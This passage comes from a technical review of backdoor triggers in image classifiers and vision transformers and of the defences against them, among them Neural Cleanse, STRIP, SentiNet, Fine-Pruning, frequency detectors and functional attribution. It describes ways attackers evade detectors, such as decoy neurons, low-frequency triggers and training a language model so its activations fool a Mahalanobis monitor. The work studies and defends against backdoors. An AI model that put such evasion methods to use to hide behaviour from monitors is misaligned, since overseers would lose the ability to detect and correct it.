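| Blended | 99.5% | 53.9% | 22.8% | 92% | 81% |
| WaNet | 75.8% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 75% | 14% |
| ISSBA | 98.0% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 89% | 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 73% | 38% |

The recall figures suggest that removing the trigger also removed part of the network's ability to recognise the target class. The TrojanNN network no longer recognised any of that class's pictures, so its ASR of zero is weak evidence that the trigger had stopped working. Such damage barely affects clean accuracy, because each class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100's test pictures. Better evidence is the share of triggered pictures classified correctly, which rose from 0.3% to 55.7% for TrojanNN. It could not have risen that far if the network had only lost the target class and the trigger still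 disrupted it as before.

The blended backdoor survived removal in more than one CIFAR-100 model. The average ASR after removal was 15.9%, but it would have been at most 9% if only one model had stayed at 53.9%, since removal brought the ASR below 5% for every other attack. This may be because the network represents a large cartoon with several directions and removal deletes only one of them. But removal worked on the blended models for CIFAR-10, where the average ASR over all attacks fell to 0.3%, so this explanation would hold only if the number of directions depends on the dataset.

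The method also works outside transformers. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, computed the same kind of direction in convolutional networks and used it to construct different-looking patterns that activate the same backdoor.

### When the trigger reaches the summary token

Steering one layer at a time, by adding the all-token direction to clean pictures, worked best in the earliest layers for BadNets, TrojanNN and the blended trigger. In those layers, each token still holds information about its own tile, and a fixed pattern always puts the same thing in the same tile. The early all-token direction was less effective for WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack, because their pixel changes vary from picture to picture and one average cannot represent them all.

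Steering only the summary token had almost no effect in the early layers for any attack. The effect then rose sharply over two or three layers, presumably because attention had by then carried information about the trigger to that token. For ISSBA, the rise came around layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. WaNet, ISSBA and BPP triggers generally reached the summary token in earlier layers than the fixed patterns did.

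Karayalçin and colleagues think this is because a token can detect WaNet, ISSBA or BPP from its own tile. These triggers add the same small disturbance across the picture, so one feature can detect it in every tile. When the trigger is a blended Hello Kitty cartoon, one tile contains an ear, another contains part of a bow and a third contains blank background. The network has to learn a different feature for each piece and then combine them, much as it has to learn what a white square looks like in one particular corner. This would explain why the blended trigger takes effect late, as a patch does, even though it covers the whole picture as WaNet does.

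The difference between BadNets and WaNet also appeared in two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, which the researchers trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Steering the summary token worked only in the last few layers for BadNets but from roughly the middle layers for WaNet. (Swin-S has no summary token, so they used the average of all its tokens.)

Covering the whole image can therefore mean only altering every tile, as a blended cartoon does, or also leaving a similar sign in each one, as WaNet, ISSBA and BPP apparently do. For WaNet, that sign is unlikely to be the overall shape of the warp, because a tile of an enlarged CIFAR picture contains only about 2.3 × 2.3 of the original pixels, and the warp moves everything in such a small area by nearly the same amount. A local trace, such as the slight blur from resampling, would be a better explanation, which is another reason to doubt that WaNet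 networks learn one specific warp.

This explanation for the early arrival is plausible but untested. WaNet, ISSBA and BPP are also fainter than the fixed patterns, and faintness might matter in some other way. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by repeating one small, faint pattern in every tile. That trigger would be fixed, like the cartoon, but the same in each tile, so it should reach the summary token early if the first explanation is right.

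### Attention layers and shuffled tiles

Results from other transformers partly support this account. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, by splitting its final representation of a picture into contributions from individual components. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer, and these heads were concentrated in the last layer. Triggers that disturb the whole picture mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. This pattern would be expected if attention has to gather information about a patch from a few tokens, while MLPs can detect a widespread disturbance in each token separately.

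Blended and patch triggers differ, however, in how they affect attention. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured which tiles each attention head draws on when it updates the summary token. Different heads concentrated on different regions of clean pictures, but a patch trigger drew nearly all of them to the same spot. When a faint pattern covered the whole picture, some heads spread their attention across most of it, while others focused on a few tiles where the pattern was most prominent. Both effects were strongest in the deeper layers. A network may thus need position-specific features for both the blended cartoon and the white square patch, but gather the results in different ways.

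In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) shuffled the tiles of pictures containing ReFool's imitation reflections. The transformers' accuracy on clean pictures fell sharply, but the ASR fell only slightly. The backdoor evidently did not need the parts of the reflection to be in their usual places, but the network could still need many features for the different parts. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a feature that detects one part may still respond after that part has moved. The same test would be more informative on the Hello Kitty blend, which is a different trigger from ReFool.

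### Adversarial perturbations that imitate a trigger

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, computed to make a network misclassify it. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction most increases the network's error, within a fixed limit per pixel. Earlier work on convolutional networks found that such perturbations often push pictures into a backdoor's target class, even though the method isn't designed to favor any particular class.

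Karayalçin and colleagues asked whether the perturbations do this by activating the backdoor. They let each colour value change by up to 8 levels out of 255, and recorded how the summary token's activations changed. They then computed the cosine similarity between that change and the backdoor direction. These are the averages for pictures that ended up in the target class, for CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning:

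| Trigger | Pictures sent to the target class, of 3,200 | Similarity, layer 5 | Similarity, layer 6 | Similarity, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 243 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Blended | 7 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| WaNet | 128 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| BPP | 1,327 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

For WaNet and BPP, the perturbations followed the backdoor direction from layer 6 onwards. More pictures reached the target class with BadNets than with WaNet, but the BadNets perturbations had almost no similarity to the backdoor direction until the last layers. The researchers attribute that late rise mostly to the pictures being classified as the target, regardless of how they got there. Counting misclassified pictures would not have revealed this difference.

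One simple explanation is the limit on pixel changes. Changing each pixel by at most 8 levels can imitate a faint disturbance, but it cannot draw a white square or reproduce a cartoon that shifts some pixels by up to 51 levels. ISSBA fits this explanation only in part. On CIFAR-100 only two pictures reached its target class, whereas on Tiny-ImageNet 2,224 of 3,200 did, with an average similarity of 0.81 in layer 6. WaNet's result also depends on the dataset, as its similarity on CIFAR-10 was only about 0.2 in the later layers.

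When the researchers started from triggered pictures instead, the perturbations moved the activations against the backdoor direction in the later layers for every attack, and about 20% to 50% of the pictures returned to their original class. This method can therefore switch off patch backdoors too, although switching a backdoor on along the same direction seems to require a faint trigger.

### Do repeated training runs give the same backdoor?

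Karayalçin and colleagues found that each attack produced a similar pattern across layers whatever the dataset or poisoning ratio. They also used the early layers to detect some backdoored models from their weights alone. Networks with similar layer patterns can still behave differently. *Exploring Functional Similarities of Backdoored Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared the predicted classes and probabilities of networks trained several times with the same attack. ISSBA networks behaved similarly from run to run, but WaNet and input-aware networks varied greatly.

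WaNet and the input-aware attack both train on near misses. A network can tell these apart from triggered pictures in more than one way, and different runs may settle on different ones. This is only a guess at why runs vary. Whatever the cause, a detector's score on a single WaNet network may partly reflect that training run, so a fair comparison with ISSBA or a patch needs several WaNet networks.

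The layer findings also may not carry over to the convolutional networks used in most detection experiments. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* ranked eight attacks by how far they separated triggered from clean activations. The correlation between rankings was 0.73 for two convolutional networks but only 0.35 for a convolutional network and a small vision transformer (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Part of that gap arose because WaNet and BPP had a much lower ASR on the transformer, and a backdoor that rarely works produces little separation between triggered and clean activations.

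## Why do tools built to find patches miss some of these triggers?

The 2021 papers that introduced WaNet and ISSBA tested these attacks against four existing tools. Neural Cleanse checks whether a model has a backdoor, and Fine-Pruning tries to remove one. STRIP and heatmap methods based on Grad-CAM check individual images. Each tool relies on a property that patch backdoors usually have and other backdoors may lack. Both papers reported that their attack got past all four tools, but these were the attackers' own tests, and some later measurements contradict them.

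### Neural Cleanse and the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target label. Getting a normal network to classify every picture as "airplane" takes a large change to the pictures, but if the network has a backdoor targeting that label, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

The tool tries each class $y_t$ as a possible target. It searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that send clean pictures to that class. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture:

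$$x' = (1-m)x + m\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\Delta} \sum_{x} \ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda |m|.$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the loss when the network does not output $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values. The weight $\lambda$ penalises large masks. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the resulting trigger still made the network classify over 99% of clean pictures as $y_t$.

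The tool then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. If $s_i$ is the mask size for class $i$ and $\tilde s$ is the median size, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_i - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\, |s_j - \tilde s|}.$$

The tool flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. Suppose five classes have mask sizes of 12, 70, 80, 90 and 110. The median is 80, the distances from it are 68, 10, 0, 10 and 30, and the median distance is 10. The first class has an index of 68/(1.4826 × 10) = 4.6, so the tool flags it. The last class has an index just above 2, but the tool doesn't flag it because its mask is larger than the median.

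This works well on patches. All six backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. For a 4 × 4 square on GTSRB, whose true mask size is 16, the tool reconstructed a mask of size 14.7 in the same corner. Larger squares were harder to detect, and the index on GTSRB fell below 2 once the square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture.

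Neural Cleanse can represent a blended trigger exactly, with a mask value of 0.2 at every pixel and Hello Kitty as the pattern. In a 32 × 32 picture, that mask has a size of 0.2 × 1,024 ≈ 205, slightly more than the 196 of a 14 × 14 square. The tool might miss this trigger because its mask is too large to stand out. But the search may find a smaller substitute if the network learned only part of the cartoon. In one face recognition network, a watermark trigger had a mask size of 3,598, but the tool activated the same backdoor with a mask of 574.

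A warp changes the pixels of each picture differently, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues criticise earlier reconstruction tools in general for assuming a static pattern in the pixels. Neural Cleanse detected the WaNet networks trained without noise mode, but Nguyen and Tran report that those trained with it passed the test on all four datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their anomaly index was lower than a clean network's.

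For ISSBA, the patterns that Li and colleagues reconstructed were meaningless, and in most of their tests the index was lower than for the white square or the nearly transparent one. The exception was a VGG-16 network trained on faces, where ISSBA had the highest index of the three. Li and colleagues still count this as a success for the attack because the pattern did not resemble the trigger, but a high index may be enough warning for someone deciding whether to install a model. The high index is plausible because ISSBA's noise is largely interchangeable between faces.

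### STRIP and overlaid pictures

A patch trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect pictures that carry a trigger. It makes copies of an incoming picture, usually 100, blends a different clean picture over each, and runs them all through the network. The predictions for a clean frog should vary as ships, trucks and other pictures are blended over it, whereas a frog with the white square should be classified as an "airplane" every time.

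The score is the average entropy of the network's answers. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for copy $n$, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

Suppose the network classifies two copies of a clean frog image. For the first, it gives "frog" and "ship" a probability of 0.5 each, so the entropy is 1. For the second, it gives "frog" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, so the entropy is 0.47. The average is 0.73. If the frog image has a trigger and the network gives "airplane" 0.99 and one other class 0.01 for both copies, the average is only 0.08.

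The defender sets the threshold using only clean pictures, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below. In one CIFAR-10 network with a small trigger, this threshold was 0.28, and STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered pictures.

The formula measures how spread out the network's predicted probabilities are for each copy, but doesn't directly measure whether the predicted class changes between copies. A network that gave nearly all the probability to "ship" for one copy and "truck" for the next would have an entropy near zero, as would one that gave nearly all of it to "airplane" every time. The method works because overlays usually make the predicted probabilities for clean pictures more spread out.

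A blended trigger can also survive the overlay. Blending in a second picture with equal weight halves the pattern's ratio but leaves the pattern in every copy. Gao and colleagues tested a Hello Kitty trigger blended over whole CIFAR-10 pictures at 70% transparency, presumably a blend ratio of 0.3. Triggered pictures had an entropy of at most 0.0024 and clean ones at least 0.0035, so STRIP separated them without error, though by a small margin.

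A fainter pattern might not survive the overlay, and *MISA* (2021) shows examples in which the trigger stopped working. In some of the backdoored networks the paper examined, the entropies of clean and triggered pictures overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

Overlaying a clean picture on a warped one adds unwarped edges. Nguyen and Tran found that this broke the trigger, and that WaNet pictures had entropies in the same range as clean ones. Noise mode may have contributed, because it trains the network to give the correct label when something disturbs the warp.

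An overlay also weakens ISSBA's noise, which then no longer matches the picture's content. Li and colleagues report higher entropy for ISSBA than for either square on both datasets, which makes ISSBA harder for STRIP to detect. But they compared the attacks only with one another, so ISSBA's entropy could still be well below that of clean pictures.

Nguyen and Tran also report that the all-to-all version of WaNet passed their tests. This is little evidence about warping, because an all-to-all attack has no single target label for Neural Cleanse to find. Predictions also should not stay constant under STRIP, since the overlay can change which class the network recognizes. Gao and colleagues had already excluded triggers whose effect depends on the original class. A patch used in an all-to-all attack would also be difficult for these tests to detect.

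### Grad-CAM and the decisive region

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the parts of a picture that raised the score for a class. It starts from the channels, or activation maps, $A^k$ of a late layer. For class $c$, it gives each map a weight $\alpha_k^c$, the average amount by which the class score would rise if an activation in that map rose slightly. The heatmap is the weighted sum, with negative values set to zero:

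$$L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

For a picture with a white square, the heatmap should be brightest around the square. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this to detect attacks. It cuts out the region where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum and pastes it onto clean pictures. If the network then gives most of these pictures the suspicious picture's label, the region probably contains a trigger.

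A large harmless region could also change the network's answers by covering the objects underneath. SentiNet therefore pastes in the same shape filled with noise and measures the network's confidence, which a small patch of noise should hardly affect. In tests on backdoors and other localised attacks, SentiNet caught an average of 96.2% of attacks and passed 95.4% of clean pictures.

A blended trigger can defeat SentiNet if the heatmap covers most of the picture. The cut-out region and the noise then hide nearly everything beneath them, so the second test can no longer distinguish a trigger from an ordinary large object. SentiNet could still work if the network relies on one compact piece of the pattern, such as Hello Kitty's bow.

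Nguyen and Tran found that heatmaps for WaNet pictures looked like those from a clean network. Li and colleagues found that heatmaps located both the white square and the nearly transparent one, but not ISSBA's noise. Neither paper gives a detection rate for the full SentiNet procedure. The heatmaps show no obvious decisive region for WaNet or ISSBA triggers, but they don't show what would happen if someone pasted part of a triggered picture onto a clean one.

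### Fine-Pruning and idle neurons

Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded only to the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) try to remove such neurons without knowing the trigger. They run clean pictures through the network, record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and delete neurons one by one, starting with the least active.

The procedure first deletes neurons that are idle on all pictures, which changes nothing. It then deletes neurons that are idle on clean pictures but respond to the trigger, which disables the backdoor. After that, it reaches neurons the model uses to classify clean pictures, and clean accuracy falls. The defender cannot tell when the second group is gone, so the procedure stops when accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%.

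The defender then fine-tunes the network by training it briefly on clean data. Fine-tuning alone may not remove a patch backdoor, because it hardly changes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures. In a traffic-sign network with a Post-it trigger, fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR only from 99% to 92%, whereas pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 29%.

An attacker can defeat pruning without changing the trigger. Liu and colleagues deleted the neurons that clean pictures leave idle, trained the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then put the idle neurons back as decoys. When they pruned a face recognition network made this way, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working, although the trigger was an ordinary pair of sunglasses. Fine-tuning removed this backdoor completely because it used neurons that clean pictures activate.

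WaNet and ISSBA may produce a similar overlap without any decoys. Li and colleagues pruned 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18 networks. ISSBA's ASR stayed above 95% on both datasets, while the white square's ASR fell sharply and the nearly transparent square's fell below 10%. In a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, 60% pruning reduced the nearly transparent square's ASR to below 10%, but ISSBA's was still above 95%. Li and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few separate neurons to recognise a simple fixed pattern, and that this may not hold for triggers that vary.

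Pruning also failed on WaNet, but both papers describe their tests as pruning alone, without the fine-tuning that completes the defence.

Later tests that included fine-tuning gave very different results. In 2023, Abad and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks for a tenth of the original training time, and the ASR of WaNet and ISSBA dropped sharply even when no neurons were pruned. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), Fine-Pruning reduced WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 4.6%, but left the patch at 71.7% and the blended trigger at 99.99%.

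The decoy experiment suggests why. If WaNet's backdoor uses the same neurons as clean pictures, the defence's first step, pruning, cannot isolate it. The second step, fine-tuning, changes exactly those neurons, so the backdoor would be vulnerable to it.

Results for the blended trigger vary by experiment. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports that Fine-Pruning cut the trigger's ASR from 97.7% to 8.3% on one dataset and from 97.6% to 34.4% on a harder one. The amount of pruning and the fine-tuning settings may matter as much as the trigger.

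### Traces in the frequency spectrum

A trigger that people can barely see may still be easy for software to detect. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) looked for triggers with the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies to abrupt ones.

For a row of two pixels with values $a$ and $b$, the transform gives a low-frequency number proportional to $a + b$ and a high-frequency number proportional to $a - b$. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. If their values are 100 and 102, they differ by only 2, but if a white patch changes the second pixel to 255, they differ by 155.

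Patches add high frequencies because they have sharp edges. In blended pictures, Hello Kitty's sharp outlines are the more likely source, and a smooth pattern would not have this effect. Zeng and colleagues attribute the high frequencies in blended pictures to the mixing of two unrelated images. That explanation is incomplete because the transform of a weighted average is the weighted average of the transforms, so mixing cannot create high frequencies that neither image had.

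Zeng and colleagues altered clean pictures by adding random rectangles, noise, shadows or a faint copy of another picture, then trained a small network to tell the transforms of altered pictures from those of unaltered ones. This detector needs neither the attacker's trigger nor the backdoored model. For comparison, they trained a second detector on the raw pixels. The table shows the share of triggered pictures each detector caught. PubFig is a set of celebrity photographs. The false-alarm rates are implied by the frequency detector's reported accuracy.

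| Dataset | Patch, frequencies | Blended, frequencies | False alarms, frequencies | Patch, raw pixels | Blended, raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 96.3% | 2% | 1.4% | 30.9% |
| GTSRB | 92.6% | 99.4% | 12% | 17.4% | 69.9% |
| PubFig | 96.9% | 100% | 1% | 72.3% | 91.8% |

The frequency detector caught the blended trigger more often than the patch on every dataset. It also caught 99.99% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a perturbation designed to be invisible, while a detector using raw pixels caught 56.5%. The raw-pixel detector's results on PubFig look good only because it also flagged about two-thirds of the clean pictures.

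The detector transferred poorly to new kinds of pictures. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, it detected 99.6% of patches but wrongly flagged about 63% of clean signs. Further training with 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced the false alarm rate to about 17%, but the detector then caught only 45.7% of blended pictures, down from 96.2%.

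Zeng and colleagues did not test the detector on WaNet or ISSBA. It might miss WaNet, because WaNet's resampling averages neighbouring pixels and so tends to remove high frequencies instead of adding them. ISSBA may be easier to catch. Zeng and colleagues note that image-generating networks leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge their internal maps, and ISSBA's encoder is of a type that also enlarges its maps.

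An attacker can also design a trigger to avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues made one by repeatedly adjusting a pattern to fool a network, filtering out the pattern's high frequencies each time. On GTSRB, this smooth trigger had an ASR of 97.9%, and the original detector caught only 55.3% of the pictures containing it. Training the detector on examples of the smooth trigger raised the detection rate to 85.5%.

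Later attacks continued in this direction. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) alters selected frequencies that the model is sensitive to, and *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) penalises visible traces in the picture and its spectrum. BackdoorBench now includes a smoothed, low-frequency trigger, as *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) describes, so researchers can test whether a detector depends on high-frequency traces.

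## Can a triggered image be caught without examining activations?

Jenner's *cupbearer*, an early software library for mechanistic anomaly detection, lets researchers combine any detector with any test task, such as flagging triggered images in a backdoored network. The library dates from March 2023, according to its entry in the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (*cupbearer*, 2023).

The main example in the *cupbearer* documentation uses a trigger smaller than a patch. A network learns to classify any MNIST digit as a zero if the top left pixel is white, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance then looks for such digits. The documentation also uses a "noise" trigger, which presumably alters the whole image, but only as a control. The network's training data contained no noisy digits, so noise should not activate the backdoor. A detector that flags noisy digits is therefore responding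 to unusual inputs instead of abnormal processing.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, used a version of this library to test detectors on quirky language models. Some of the detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how the model's answer would change if one component's activations were different. According to *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these consistently beat detectors that looked only at activations. Attribution patching still depends on activations, and an attacker can train a model to make triggered activations look normal.

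Functional attribution, a method from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, does not use activations. It changes the network's weights slightly and checks which images the change affects in the same way. If the network recognises two airplanes with the same wing detector, damaging that detector should lower its confidence in both. If a frog with a trigger gets the label "airplane" from a trigger detector, damaging the wing detector should hardly affect the network's confidence in that label.

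### Disturbing the weights

The method works as follows:

1. Run every trusted and test image through the network and record the predicted class. For a triggered frog, this is "airplane".
2. Change all the weights slightly.
3. Compute each image's loss again, using the class from step 1 as the correct label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Each image now has a list of losses, its loss trace.
5. Measure how closely each test image's trace follows the traces of the trusted images.

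Predicted classes are the right labels for this purpose, because the defender wants to know why the network answered "airplane".

In the image experiments, Lyons Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250, which left 1,750 losses per image. Each step starts from the previous weights $w_t$ and computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

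Here $L_B$ is the total loss on a batch of $m$ clean images from a set of $n$, $w^*$ are the original weights, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The first term in the brackets pulls the weights towards values that classify clean images well, and the second pulls them back towards $w^*$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of these pulls, and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, a weight that did not affect the clean loss would typically differ from its original value by about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$.

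This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how individual training examples influence a model's behaviour. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced the training examples with trusted images because a defender may not have the training data.

### From loss traces to a score

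The usual measure of how closely two traces $\ell$ and $\ell'$ move together is their Pearson correlation:

$$\rho(\ell, \ell') = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ell, \ell')}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell)\,\text{Var}(\ell')}}.$$

It is 1 if the losses rise and fall in proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Here are some invented traces with only four disturbances:

| Disturbance | Trusted airplane | Clean test airplane | Triggered frog |
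|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The trusted airplane's losses differ from their mean by −0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.15, and the test airplane's by −0.3, 0, 0 and 0.3. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.09. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.18}$, the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, gives a correlation of 0.95. The frog's differences are 0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.3. Their products with the trusted airplane's differences add up to 0, so the correlation is 0.

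The frog's losses also vary more than the airplanes'. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that this is common among anomalous images. Large swings can make the covariance between two traces large even when the traces are only loosely related. Correlation avoids this problem because rescaling the losses does not change it, as *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) points out.

The detector has to combine a test image's correlations with all the trusted images into one score. The simplest way is to take the mean. The per-class version averages the correlations within each class $c$ and keeps the highest average:

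$$\text{score}(x) = \max_c \frac{1}{|D_T^c|}\sum_{z \in D_T^c}\rho(\ell_x, \ell_z),$$

where $D_T^c$ contains the trusted images of class $c$. A low score is suspicious in both versions.

Suppose there are ten equally large classes, and a clean airplane has an average correlation of 0.9 with trusted airplanes and 0.2 with trusted images in each of the other nine classes. Its mean score is (0.9 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.27, but its per-class score, the highest class average, is 0.9. A triggered frog with a correlation of 0.1 with every class would score 0.1 on both, so the per-class score separates the two images much better. This advantage may shrink with many classes and few trusted images in each, because the highest of many noisy averages can be high by chance.

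A third version replaces Pearson correlation with the concordance correlation coefficient, which also falls when two traces have different means or variances. The traces (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (1, 2, 3) have a Pearson correlation of 1 but a concordance of only about 0.03. This can help because triggered images tend to have higher and more variable losses under disturbance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that the backdoor is more fragile than the features the network uses for natural images.

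### Why a backdoor might respond differently

Changing a network's weights in some directions, called sharp, quickly ruins its predictions on clean images, while changing them in other directions, called flat, barely affects those predictions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, because one that relied on sharp directions would lower clean accuracy and an ordinary test would probably reveal it.

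The gradient $g(z)$ shows how fast the loss on image $z$ changes with each weight. If the disturbances are small, the covariance between two images' losses is approximately

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_z, \ell_{z'}) \approx g(z)^\top \Sigma\, g(z'), \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how far the sampling moves the weights in each direction.

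Suppose a network has two weights that vary independently. Raising the first by 0.01 adds 0.2 to the loss on a trusted airplane image without changing the loss on a triggered frog image, while raising the second by the same amount adds 0.3 to the frog's loss without changing the airplane's. The two losses then have zero covariance, however much the weights vary. The covariance is also zero in a large network if the gradients for clean images lie entirely in sharp directions and those for triggered images lie entirely in flat directions.

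Real gradients overlap, and the overlap matters because the sampling moves furthest in flat directions. Even a small flat component in the clean gradients can therefore contribute a lot to the covariance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for detection that allows for this:

$$R^2 A > 1.$$

The ratio $R$ compares how much trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients and with triggered ones. The ratio $A$ is the variance that the disturbances cause in a triggered image's loss divided by the variance they cause in a clean image's loss, after scaling both gradients to the same length. A large $A$ helps detection because the correlation divides by the size of the image's own loss changes, so changes that the trusted images do not share lower the correlation.

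Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the argument on a network small enough to compute the whole Hessian. It had about 12,500 weights and classified MNIST digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They trained it on clean digits, then added a backdoor whose trigger was random noise blended in at a ratio of 0.2, with 2% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was 93.5% and the ASR was 97.6%.

They then split the squared length of each gradient, which they call its energy, among the Hessian's directions. Reaching 90% of the energy took the 208 sharpest directions for clean images and the 1,605 sharpest for triggered ones. The change in weights that installed the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. But 1,605 directions are only about 13% of the total, so "flat" here means flatter than for clean images. $R^2A$ was 1.15, only a little above the threshold.

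The condition may understate the separation because its derivation assumes that all components of any two gradients have the same sign. In the small network, triggered gradients agreed in sign with trusted gradients less often than clean gradients did, which should further lower the correlation between triggered and trusted gradients.

Some of the difference may come from the wrong label rather than the trigger, as with the layer-wise cosine detector. The trusted and clean images were all zeros, whereas the triggered images presumably showed other digits.

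Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer their theory as geometric intuition because their approximation assumes a Hessian without completely flat directions, and real neural networks do have such directions. They also say that larger networks may have different properties from their small one.

### No assumption about the trigger's shape

Functional attribution can detect a white square, a blended cartoon, a warp or ISSBA's hidden noise if the network processes it with different weight directions from those it uses for trusted images. The method does not rely on a small region, a repeated pixel pattern or a trigger that survives an overlay. On BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 models, it worked against all three spread-out triggers, though not equally well.

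Functional attribution may also work when an attacker has disguised the activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a language model with a backdoor and penalised it whenever a Mahalanobis detector could distinguish triggered prompts from normal ones. Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of 0.660, and the best of the four activation-based detectors they tried reached 0.910, compared with 1.000 for functional attribution.

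In a summary for general readers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues write that functional attribution avoids "assumptions attackers can game". That claim is too strong. They trained the model to evade Mahalanobis distance, but an attacker who controls training could instead penalise differences between the loss traces of triggered and clean inputs. Jenner recommends testing a detector by fine-tuning models to evade it, and no one has yet tested functional attribution this way.

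A low score also does not prove that the model has a backdoor. On a network without one, a version of the method reached an AUROC of 0.982 at detecting adversarial perturbations made by projected gradient descent. This is reasonable for a detector of abnormal processing, but an operator would still have to find out what caused the alarm.

### Judging many images together

The scores described so far are computed for each test image separately. If the defender can collect many images first, the detector can look for groups among them. EleutherAI expects this to help when a model has only a few abnormal ways of working, because the collection will then contain many examples of each. It should help less if every anomaly has a different cause. On the quirky language models, which have one abnormal way of answering, EleutherAI's best average AUROC was 0.87 for judging inputs separately and 0.94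 for judging them together.

For images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues convert each correlation into a distance, $1 - \rho$, and use UMAP to place similar images close together on a map. An image's score is its average distance on the map from the ten nearest trusted images. They attribute part of the improvement over separate scoring to triggered images having similar loss traces, since those images all use the same backdoor. This could also help detect ISSBA images if the network recognises their different noise patterns in the same way.

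This explanation is less certain because the method sets the distance between any two images with the same predicted class to infinity before making the map. It does so because such images have some correlation anyway, for instance through the final layer's bias towards "airplane". But all successfully triggered images have the same predicted class, so this also removes the direct links between them. They can form a group only through their similar relations to images of other classes.

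On CIFAR-10, the test also had 4,500 triggered images to group, alongside 5,000 clean ones, whereas an attacker might submit only a few among thousands of ordinary images. An operator who waits to collect a large set also cannot withhold the model's first wrong answers.

### Trusted images and computing time

With only 50 trusted images, five from each class, the per-class score detected blended triggers on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.988. More trusted images improved detection, but only slightly beyond 250. The method also requires a second set of clean images, normally 2,500, to guide the weight disturbances. Lyons Keenan and colleagues apparently did not reduce that set in this test, so 50 may understate how much clean data a defender needs.

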